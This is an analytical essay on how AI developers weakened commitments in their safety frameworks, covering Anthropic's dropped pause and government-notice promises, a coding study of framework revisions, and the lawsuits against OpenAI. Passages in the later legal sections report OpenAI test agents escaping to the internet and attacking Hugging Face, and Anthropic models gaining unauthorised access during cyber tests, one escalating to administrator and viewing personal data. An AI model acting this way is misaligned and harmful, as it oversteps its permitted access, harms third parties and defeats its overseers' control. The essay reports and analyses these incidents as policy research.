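Third-party involvement and disclosure are the closest match to outward-facing commitments. They account for 67 of the 480 material changes. (The published counts of 306 changes and 173 additions add up to 479.) On the strict reading, 10 of 17 changes to third-party involvement and 29 of 42 changes to disclosure were silent. That is 39 of 59 (66 per cent), compared with 213 of 333 (64 per cent) for everything else. On the lenient reading, the figures are 32 and 30 per cent.

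Zhu did not make this calculation and draws no inference from differences between categories. With only 17 changes, the underlying strict rate for third-party involvement could plausibly lie between 36 and 78 per cent. Still, there is no sign here that companies were quieter about changing their promises to outsiders than about other changes.

Comparing promises to outsiders with just one of the seven categories, picked after seeing the figures, would prove very little. The "consequence of a result" category, which includes promises to pause training, has a strict rate of 53 per cent, 13 points lower than the rate for promises to outsiders. But governance, which is largely about who decides what inside the company, has the highest strict rate of all. The categories are also an imperfect fit. Third-party involvement, for example, includes Anthropic's plans for independent audits of its security,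 which were to report to management.

More importantly, the silent rate does not measure how often companies cut commitments. A company that dropped all its commitments to outsiders and announced every deletion would have a silent rate of zero. Testing the claim requires the share of commitments in each category that developers weakened or removed, which Zhu's published tables do not give. They count changes by category without separating cuts from improvements and additions, and they do not show how many commitments in each category stayed the same. The share can be calculated from the coding sheet released with the study, which records the category and outcome of each row.

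The published totals allow a rough check. Even if all 67 changes to third-party involvement and disclosure were weakenings, at least 163 of the 230 weakenings were in other categories. So most weakenings affected something other than promises to outsiders, though that may only be because frameworks contain fewer such promises.

The other check is the overall rate of weakening. The older versions in the twelve pairs contain 536 commitments in total, counting a commitment again each time it went through a revision. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 43 per cent of them. The share was 81 per cent (56 of 69) in Anthropic's rewrite and 73 per cent (30 of 41) in OpenAI's.

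With rates that high, a lost promise to outsiders is about what one would expect. Even if Anthropic had weakened every such promise, the rate would have been only 19 percentage points higher than for the framework as a whole. In fact, it kept its yearly compliance review and strengthened its public reporting on risk. The two best-known revisions are therefore poor evidence that promises to outsiders are especially easy to cut. Revisions that weakened few commitments would be a better test, such as Meta's in 2026 (11 of 49 weakened) or Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (6 of 39). If those weakenings fell mainly on promises to outsiders, that would be good evidence for the claim.

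### How far to trust the coding

Language models did much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, assisted with the first pass over all 710 rows. Zhu then judged 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. No other human coded the material, and the person who settled disputed cases had also designed the rules and held the hypothesis.

Zhu had the same model repeat the first pass three times, re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat disagreed, and had fresh copies of the model recode those rows without seeing the earlier answers. These checks changed 125 judgements about whether a company had announced a change, 84 of them from silent to partially announced. As a result, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The strict rate therefore deserves more confidence, and the lenient rate is too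 unstable to rely on heavily.

The study's figures on cuts to commitments are more reliable than its figures on unannounced changes, which gave the study its title, because coders agreed more about the cuts. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows, and Zhu measured their agreement with the study's codes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.92 on whether a commitment had become stronger, become weaker or stayed the same. It was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions.

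All the models came from Anthropic, and they coded Anthropic's own revisions among others. The results are hardly favourable to the company, and Zhu released the passages behind each judgement so that others can check them. A second team of human coders would still be a considerable improvement.

The sample is small too, with seven companies and twelve pairs, and there is no comparison with other kinds of corporate policy, so a strict rate of 64 per cent might be ordinary. The main counts also leave out edits that companies made without a new version label. Meta, for example, made two material changes to version 1.1 of its framework this way by late March 2025. One narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that merely match the most capable existing ones.

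### What scores of the frameworks add

Some of xAI's weakenings affected promises to outsiders, which the counts alone don't show. Stelling and colleagues found these changes when they compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework while scoring the twelve frameworks. xAI had committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards by attacking them. It replaced this with a statement that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to a statement that it may do so. Its scores fell for outside verification, external audit and sharing information with outsiders.

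Google DeepMind weakened different kinds of commitments in version 3.0 of its framework. The company made its capability thresholds less precise, made updates to its safety arguments optional and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when making deployment decisions. Of the changes that Stelling and colleagues list, only the removal of the names of the three councils that might review the company's decisions was mainly about what outsiders could see. These are selected examples rather than a full count, but the contrast suggests that developers don't always cut the same kind of promise first.

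The scores show how strong the promises were to begin with. On transparency about evaluation results, Anthropic scored 77 per cent against 34 overall, OpenAI 64 against 33, Microsoft 64 against 18 and Google DeepMind 43 against 20. Promises to disclose were therefore among the better parts of these frameworks when compared with practice in other high-risk industries. Promises of outside scrutiny scored lower. No company scored above 25 per cent for letting third parties vet or contribute to its test procedures, and all twelve scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This fits the idea that companies find it easier to promise information than access, though the scores measure what a framework contains, not how well it works.

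Some of these scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 90 per cent for sharing information with governments and industry, based on its promises to notify the US government and to share its capability lists. Anthropic has since dropped both promises, so a new assessment might well give it a lower score for information sharing. Its newer external reviews, however, would probably earn it more than zero for non-interference.

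### Whether companies disclose less

These counts and scores all concern promises, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure. Each year since 2023, academic researchers have scored major developers on 100 indicators of what they make public about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the first edition's 37. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

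Part of this fall comes from a change in the test. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and the researchers made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's official project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14 points. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six of the thirteen themselves, including Anthropic.

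Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Safety frameworks, however, deal with other kinds of disclosure. Most of the indicators concern training data, computing resources, the model's basic properties and how people use it. Only a minority cover topics such as risk evaluations, outside testing, risk thresholds and coordination with governments. OpenAI's score fell in the same year that it added a promise to publish its safety test results, and the two do not necessarily conflict.

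IBM scored 95, and the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one. They also found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and that some had set up internal processes for preparing them when the 2024 edition required such reports. How much a company discloses therefore seems to depend in part on whether it has made someone responsible for disclosure.

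## Who inside a company defends a promise

Making someone responsible for disclosure seems to help a company disclose more. The constituency argument applies the same idea to safety promises. People whose work depends on a promise have a reason to defend it, so a company can most easily drop the promises that no one's work depends on.

Suppose a developer promises to make its models hard to misuse. It hires engineers to build filters, gives them a budget and judges them by how well the filters work. The engineers' jobs and reputations are now tied to the promise. If managers propose to drop it, the engineers will probably hear early and object. Managers who expect those objections may decide to keep the promise.

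If a developer promises to notify a government agency when a model crosses a threshold, one policy officer can keep that promise with a single message, perhaps once in several years. The company doesn't need to hire anyone for it, and no team will miss a target if the promise is dropped. The agency would benefit from the notice, but it has no vote on revisions and may never find out that the company dropped the promise. A promise to consult outsiders may have defenders inside the company, depending on whether the staff who run the assessments find the advice useful.

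This argument is weakest in assuming that staff who do the work behind a promise will defend it, because they may see the work as a burden. For example, Anthropic had required itself to reassess a model after every three months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced the teams doing this work to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Conversely, someone who joined a company because it had promised to pause may fight for that promise without ever having worked on it.

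### A rule for when managers cut a promise

The argument can be put as a simple rule. Managers have reason to cut a promise when the cost of keeping it is greater than the internal resistance plus the expected penalty from outside:

C > R + (q × D)

C is the cost of keeping the promise, and R is the trouble that staff, directors or trustees would make for managers who dropped it. The outside penalty is the chance that outsiders notice (q) times the damage if they do (D), such as hostile press or stricter regulation. If a promise applies only in some circumstances, C is the cost of acting on it times the chance that those circumstances arise.

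All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Promise | C | R | q × D | R + (q × D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an agency | 3 | 1 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 2 | Cut |
| Publish a regular risk report | 10 | 8 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 13.4 | Kept |
| Pause, with a 5% chance of having to | 5% × 400 = 20 | 25 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 45 | Kept |
| Pause, with a 30% chance of having to | 30% × 400 = 120 | 25 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 45 | Cut |

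The notice is by far the easiest of these promises to cut, since managers face a barrier of only 2. The barrier for the pause is 45, but managers cut that promise too once they think they may really have to pause. A company that drops a pause promise has therefore shown that keeping it had become very burdensome, not that such promises are easy to drop. In this example, it also matters a great deal whether anyone is watching. If outsiders were certain to spot a missing notice, the barrier would rise from 2 to 6 and managers would keep the promise.

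The rule can fit almost any pattern of cuts if we choose the numbers afterwards, so testing it requires some independent sign of how much resistance there was to cutting each promise.

The rule also assumes that somebody weighs each promise, which may not happen in a full rewrite. Someone has to delete a clause to remove it from an existing text, but a fresh draft leaves it out unless someone adds it back, so a promise that nobody champions can disappear without anyone deciding against it. This may have happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped, without explanation, its commitment to notify the US government.

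### What organisation theory predicts

The constituency argument resembles the economist Mancur Olson's claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Disclosure burdens a few identifiable people in a company, such as lawyers and security staff, while its benefits are spread thinly across the public. On this reasoning, promises to the public should be among the first to be cut. A notice to one agency is less clear-cut, because a single recipient that values the notice is well placed to complain if it stops.

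Later work on organisations suggests a different answer. Zhu uses three such works to explain why developers leave changes out of their own accounts, and the same ideas bear on which promises developers drop.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the formal structures outsiders expect of them, because these bring legitimacy, and then keep those structures separate from their daily work. If AI developers behave like this, we should expect them to keep conspicuous promises to outsiders and loosen the limits that get in the way of building models. The constituency argument implies nearly the opposite. A confidential notice would still be vulnerable, since a company gets little public credit for a message the public never sees.

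Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) describes organisations that answer some demands with talk and conflicting demands with action. A developer like this would say more about safety while loosening its limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both did something like this when they loosened limits and added new reporting. But an honest company that had concluded it could not keep a promise might also replace it with a fuller account of what it was doing, so the combination alone doesn't establish hypocrisy.

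Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger offers a less cynical explanation. Vaughan found that specialisation kept every part of the organisation from seeing how far the whole had departed from its own standards, a condition she called structural secrecy. Her finding suggests that the drafters of safety frameworks lose track of promises they aren't paying attention to. A notice that nobody works on could easily be lost this way, but so could an obscure internal procedure.

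Zhu thinks structural secrecy fits the many changes that companies announced only in general terms. But structural secrecy does not explain why companies were vaguer about changes that weakened their promises than about improvements. Meyer and Rowan's theory and Brunsson's fit that pattern better. None of this settles which promises companies cut first. Of these theories, only Olson's gives a clear reason to expect them to start with promises to outsiders.

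### How Anthropic's policy put teams to work

The fullest published account from inside a developer is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main focus. He also led the rewrite he defends in the post, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

Karnofsky describes the policy as a "forcing function", a commitment that pushes people to do work they might otherwise put off. His main example is protection against jailbreaks, which trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. Anthropic's researchers prioritized filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required models to resist jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

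Engineers had to fit the filters into Anthropic's live systems and keep them running cheaply as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views on what was dangerous, so the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with several departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, only some people would have prioritized the goal, and the protection would have been weak.

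He is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort. Some commenters on the post doubted how strong the protection was. One who had helped break the filters for biological weapons wrote that doing so took around 40 person-hours, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw.

Karnofsky considers the effect on security more mixed. The policy led to a concerted effort across the company. Much of that effort went into limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy a model's weights. But he worries that this drew attention away from less glamorous security work. Staff also disagreed about what the company had promised. Some thought the standard required it to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

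Karnofsky's account is good evidence that a promise can create the kind of constituency the argument requires. It is weaker evidence that the constituency then defends the promise, because he describes teams working towards a goal, not resisting its removal. He also attributes most of the policy's force to everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support. Anyone who endangered it could expect "friction and potential escalation". An internal promise may therefore get some of its strength from being published.

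The same policy had little effect on preparations for the next level of safeguards. The goals for that level seemed "daunting and abstract", and the urgency of the earlier work had gone. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

### What Karnofsky reports about disclosure, review and notice

Disclosure also affected daily work. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wanted a report explaining to the board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that writing it exposed the weakest points in the company's case. Later, when colleagues discussed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

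This case clearly shows that cutting a disclosure promise can matter inside a company. A safety engineer who opposed a risky exemption could use the coming report as an argument against it. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from publication, since the board would have read the explanation too.

Karnofsky supported outside review, but it had less support than the reports did. He calls it high-stakes because Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer. It would have chosen the reviewer itself, and it could not easily argue in public about confidential details. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing.

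Anthropic therefore made review compulsory only for far more capable models, though Karnofsky wrote that the company was aiming for regular reviews as soon as possible and had already begun one. He would have preferred a somewhat lower threshold, but the one in version 3.0 partly reflects a lack of time, because refining it "isn't where we chose to spend the energy". A promise can lose out to other priorities even when someone who helped draft it supports it.

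Karnofsky does not mention the dropped notice to the US government in his long post, and neither do the people who argued with him in the comments. GovAI did not include it among the six main changes it identified in version 3.0. These people read safety frameworks closely, and many of them cared a great deal about the pause. If they missed the notice or thought it too minor to mention, the outside penalty for dropping it must have been close to zero. Someone inside Anthropic may have objected privately, and the officials who would have received the notice are unlikely to complain on an internet forum.

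Governments' loss of direct notice is another small sign that they lacked a defender. METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested that a developer might continue despite unacceptable risks if reckless competitors left it no good alternative, but would then have to say so explicitly to its employees, its board and "state authorities". Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such a comparison with competitors, and employees get to read it. Government officials can read the public version, but Anthropic no longer promises to notify them directly.

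### The promise to pause

Anthropic twice weakened its promise to pause. If people defend the promises that shape their work, this one should have been among the least likely to be weakened. It gave security and safeguards teams a deadline, with a severe consequence for missing it, and outsiders cared about it too.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. In its changelog, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models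 without adequate safeguards.

The company kept a narrower promise to pause training, but dropped that too in February 2026. It also moved its more demanding security standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One of these standards is roughly equivalent to RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It must then be able to argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Since April 2026, its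 policy has also said that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Engineers had built these protections, and staff across the company were running them. The standards it gave up were for future models, and hardly anyone had found a practical way to start on them. The constituency argument therefore fits this case better than one might expect, provided that it is about promises with established teams working on them and not about internal promises in general.

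However, the sacrifice each promise requires also explains this pattern. Existing safeguards take fairly little to maintain, whereas Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the higher standards in time without pausing, potentially for years. He reports that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Like the pause in the invented example, the promise required a much greater sacrifice as the time to act on it approached.

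Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and calls the process "very long and effortful". He also says people inside the company discussed at length whether the new safety roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. He doesn't say who objected or what caused the delay. It sounds as if some people defended the pause, but there is no comparable sign that anyone defended the notice. This is the best available evidence that outward-facing notification is easier to cut than an internal limit, though it comes from one insider at one company.

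### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but a company that is careful alone loses out. Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do useful safety research.

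In its announcement, Anthropic added that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, which left it with a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act. The company could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

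Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, at enormous cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a pause. If he is right, the promise to pause was worsening the information Anthropic could give outsiders.

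One critic in the comments drew the opposite lesson. If the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risks, the critic argued, that was a reason to doubt its ability to govern itself, and the company had responded by committing itself to less. Karnofsky replied that he meant the ordinary psychological pressure that makes people reluctant to admit mistakes, not pressure from executives. His reply answers the suggestion of misconduct but not the criticism itself, since that pressure can distort a risk assessment too.

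Others objected that Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The policy's text had always allowed for revision, but people who heard from employees that it was binding had some reason to rely on that.

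One commenter objected by comparing the promise to pause to nuclear deterrence, where a threat can prevent an attack even though carrying it out would do no good. By the same logic, a credible promise to pause might have discouraged a race, and it should not have been abandoned just because pausing looked unwise once the race was under way. This argument holds only if the promise would have led competitors to hold back. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and even the commenter was not sure that a credible promise would have prevented the race.

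GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and its policy already made an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards. But they worried that merely publishing a report admitting to unacceptable risk would not provoke the same public scrutiny, and possibly regulation, as deploying a dangerous model in breach of a promise. They also feared that other developers would use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency.

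GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its new safety goals. Such a promise would cost relatively little and would create a team with a stake in the goals.

Anthropic has since slowed down without a promise that clearly required it. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so work on the risks can keep up. He then announced, in a passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He described the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident. Evidently a limit can have a powerful supporter inside the company even when it is no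 longer in the policy. But outsiders have no assurance that he or a successor will make the same choice again.

### Similar changes at Meta and OpenAI

In April 2026, Meta loosened a limit on releasing high-risk models, changing the label from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The texts that Zhu reproduces differ less than these labels do. Under the old version, Meta would withhold the model and try to reduce its risk to a moderate level. Under the new one, Meta will still not release the model externally unless it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, even when people try to defeat them. The default has changed from refusal to conditional release, and Meta judges whether the condition is met.

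OpenAI's change in April 2025 was more directly about competition. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it said it would publicly acknowledge any change. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported mixed reactions. Some safety researchers praised the company for clearer risk categories. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, saw a race to the bottom, and the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions.

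Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI had not listed this change in its changelog. Adler's objection suggests that a promise's defenders may include people who have left the company. None of the critics whom Goldman and Kahn quote mentioned OpenAI's weakened promises of independent audits and government access. As with Anthropic's notice, the public argument was about risks and limits, and the loss of outside scrutiny attracted little attention.

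All three companies loosened limits on their own work, which counts heavily against any simple claim that developers cut promises to outsiders before they loosen such limits. The pattern is closer to what Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised more public reporting in the same revisions.

### Whether public reporting has defenders of its own

Anthropic's Risk Reports have much more support inside the company than a notice to an agency could have. Company experts must draft each report and collect comments from colleagues before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Because this work recurs every few months, it becomes part of people's jobs. Safety staff can also use it in arguments with colleagues, as the earlier report on safeguards showed.

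Policy staff can use the reports as evidence when they deal with governments. Anthropic hopes that publicising the gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry will lead to better policy, and its policy staff would lose that evidence if the reports stopped. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei linked to the August Risk Report when describing Anthropic's efforts to inform the public. A chief executive who cites the reports to show that his company is responsible would find it awkward to discontinue them. The interests of communications staff are harder to guess. They can point to the reports when critics accuse the company of secrecy, but they also have to deal with the press coverage when a report contains bad news.

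Some employees might give up their jobs to defend candour. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, apparently an Anthropic employee, thought that "easily a dozen people" would resign and speak out if the company hid serious evidence of risk to avoid regulation. Those resignations would put strong pressure on the company, but it would take a scandal to prompt them. Few people are likely to resign because a company has changed "will notify" to "may notify" or deleted a sentence about a government agency.

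Having readers inside the company did not protect every part of the reporting. Anthropic restricted access to the unredacted reports in July 2026, even though the people who lost access were employees who could see it happening. Employees who still see the full reports do not need the public version themselves.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust may be a more durable defender, since its role is to oversee the company and it has no product to ship. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so under the policy the board could remove the Trust's powers over outside review without the Trust's consent.

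## Legal, competitive and security costs of keeping the promises

A promise that nobody inside a company defends can still survive if nobody has a reason to remove it. The legal, competitive and security drawbacks of keeping promises to outsiders may give developers such a reason. These drawbacks are real, but they come mainly from publishing information, so they explain much less about Anthropic's notice to the US government, which the company could have sent privately.

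### Lawsuits over published safety statements

A developer that publishes a safety promise and then ignores it may have misled people who relied on it, and US states can sue companies for misleading the public. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state has to prove only that a false statement was likely to deceive people, not that it fooled a particular customer.

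California used this law against OpenAI in November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A separate claim, that OpenAI created a public nuisance, concerns the danger itself. No court has ruled on either claim.

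The disputed assurances were about OpenAI's own testing practices. In the opening summary of the case, the Attorney General does not tie them to particular clauses of the Preparedness Framework, or to any promise to publish results or notify a government. A company can face a deception claim over any promise it publishes, whoever the promise was meant to benefit. A state would have at least as good a case against a developer that broke a published promise to pause as against one that failed to send a promised notice, and could probably show the harm from the broken pause more easily. Developers who fear such claims therefore have a reason to trim their published internal limits too.

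Cutting promises from a safety framework would not remove much of the legal risk. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the complaint quotes OpenAI's website, which calls safety "core to our mission", and LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections". A company that deletes clauses from its framework but still advertises itself as safe could still face claims like these. Deleting a promise also does not remove liability for the period when it was in force, and if the company does not announce the deletion, people may keep relying on the old version.

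Published findings carry a different risk, because they can show what a company knew. California's Attorney General argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and points out that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A risk report could be used as evidence in the same way. If a developer publishes a finding that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, releases the model anyway and a disaster follows, the victims' lawyers will cite that report. The damages could be enormous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

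Keeping quiet offers only limited protection, however, because states can demand documents. OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In response to subpoenas, it also handed over redacted copies of a few dozen messages in which it had described security incidents to outsiders. Private notices can therefore become evidence, but so can the company's internal records, which usually contain the same facts. A developer that dropped its promise to tell outsiders would still create this evidence unless it also stopped investigating or stopped writing down what it found.

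### Fines for breaking one's own framework

California's fines for developers that violate their own frameworks give companies a more direct reason to promise less, since every promise beyond the legal minimum adds some risk of a fine. Precise promises are riskier than vague ones because outsiders can more easily tell when a company has broken them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, so company lawyers can't be sure how much precision is safe and may be more cautious.

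A dispute in February 2026 showed how loose wording can help a developer. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As Fortune (2026) reported, the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". A clearer promise would have left OpenAI less room to disagree. The company could remove the ambiguity by making the promise either firmer or narrower, and the threat of fines gives it a reason to make the promise narrower.

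The fines are small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer probably has more to fear from the investigation, the bad publicity and the help that an official finding would give to people suing it for other reasons.

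Anthropic's weakening of its promise to publish breaches of its policy fits this explanation better than its other cuts do. When the company disclosed in 2024 that it had finished some tests three days late, it risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, a similar disclosure could amount to admitting a violation of California law. Anthropic weakened the promise in February 2026 but has not given legal risk as the reason. It had been working on the rewrite for a year, so the timing may be a coincidence.

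Anthropic has also found a way to limit this risk without deleting promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as California or any other government defines it, and leaves legal definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". If a court accepted that the compliance document is the only framework the law enforces, Anthropic could make bolder promises in its voluntary policy without risking a fine. A court might not accept this, and the rules against deceiving the public apply to both documents. But if a court did accept it, the fines would be a poor explanation for anything Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy, including the notice to the government.

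### What Anthropic told investors

Once a company sells shares to the public, shareholders who lose money can also sue, arguing that its safety promises misled them. But US securities law holds a company liable if it leaves important facts out of the document it files to register its shares, so a developer planning a share sale has a legal reason to disclose some risks it might prefer to keep quiet.

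Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that balance, so the public and the government agencies to whom Anthropic makes its outward-facing promises cannot.

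Anthropic described its safety measures cautiously in its IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company admits the need to build the best models could conflict with its safety practices. Its models' abilities might then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching protections. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will host outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Legal advice may have shaped this language, since modest promises are easier to defend in court. But Anthropic had already loosened its limits in February, eight months before the filing, and gave competition as the reason.

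Anthropic was strikingly open elsewhere in the filing. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

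Such warnings make it hard for shareholders to claim they weren't told about the danger. They might also help someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models argue that the company knew about the danger. Anthropic accepted that risk when staying silent could also have led to lawsuits. A developer that deletes a voluntary promise to publish usually faces no comparable penalty for staying silent.

### Why silence should look bad, and when it doesn't

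Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, showed separately in 1981 why companies might disclose information even if no law requires it. Suppose many developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove its score at no cost. If none of them publishes, customers will assume that each scores 50, the average, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent developers falls to 25, so those above 25 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the lowest-scoring developer has nothing to gain, and customers can safely assume that any developer that stays silent has the lowest score.

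Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that this reasoning fails when disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors can use the information. In a simplified version, suppose that publishing costs a developer *c* points and that developers below some cutoff *t* stay silent. Their average score is then *t*/2, which is what customers assume about them. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

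t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If publishing hurts a developer as much as a 10-point drop in its score would, developers that score below 20 stay silent, and if the harm equals a 30-point drop, all those below 60 do. Customers can no longer tell whether a silent developer has bad results or valuable secrets, so they judge silence less harshly.

A promise to publish matters when the results are bad or valuable to competitors, since a developer would publish good results anyway. These are also the occasions when keeping the promise hurts the developer most. A developer that drops the promise can still publish good results and is free to withhold the rest.

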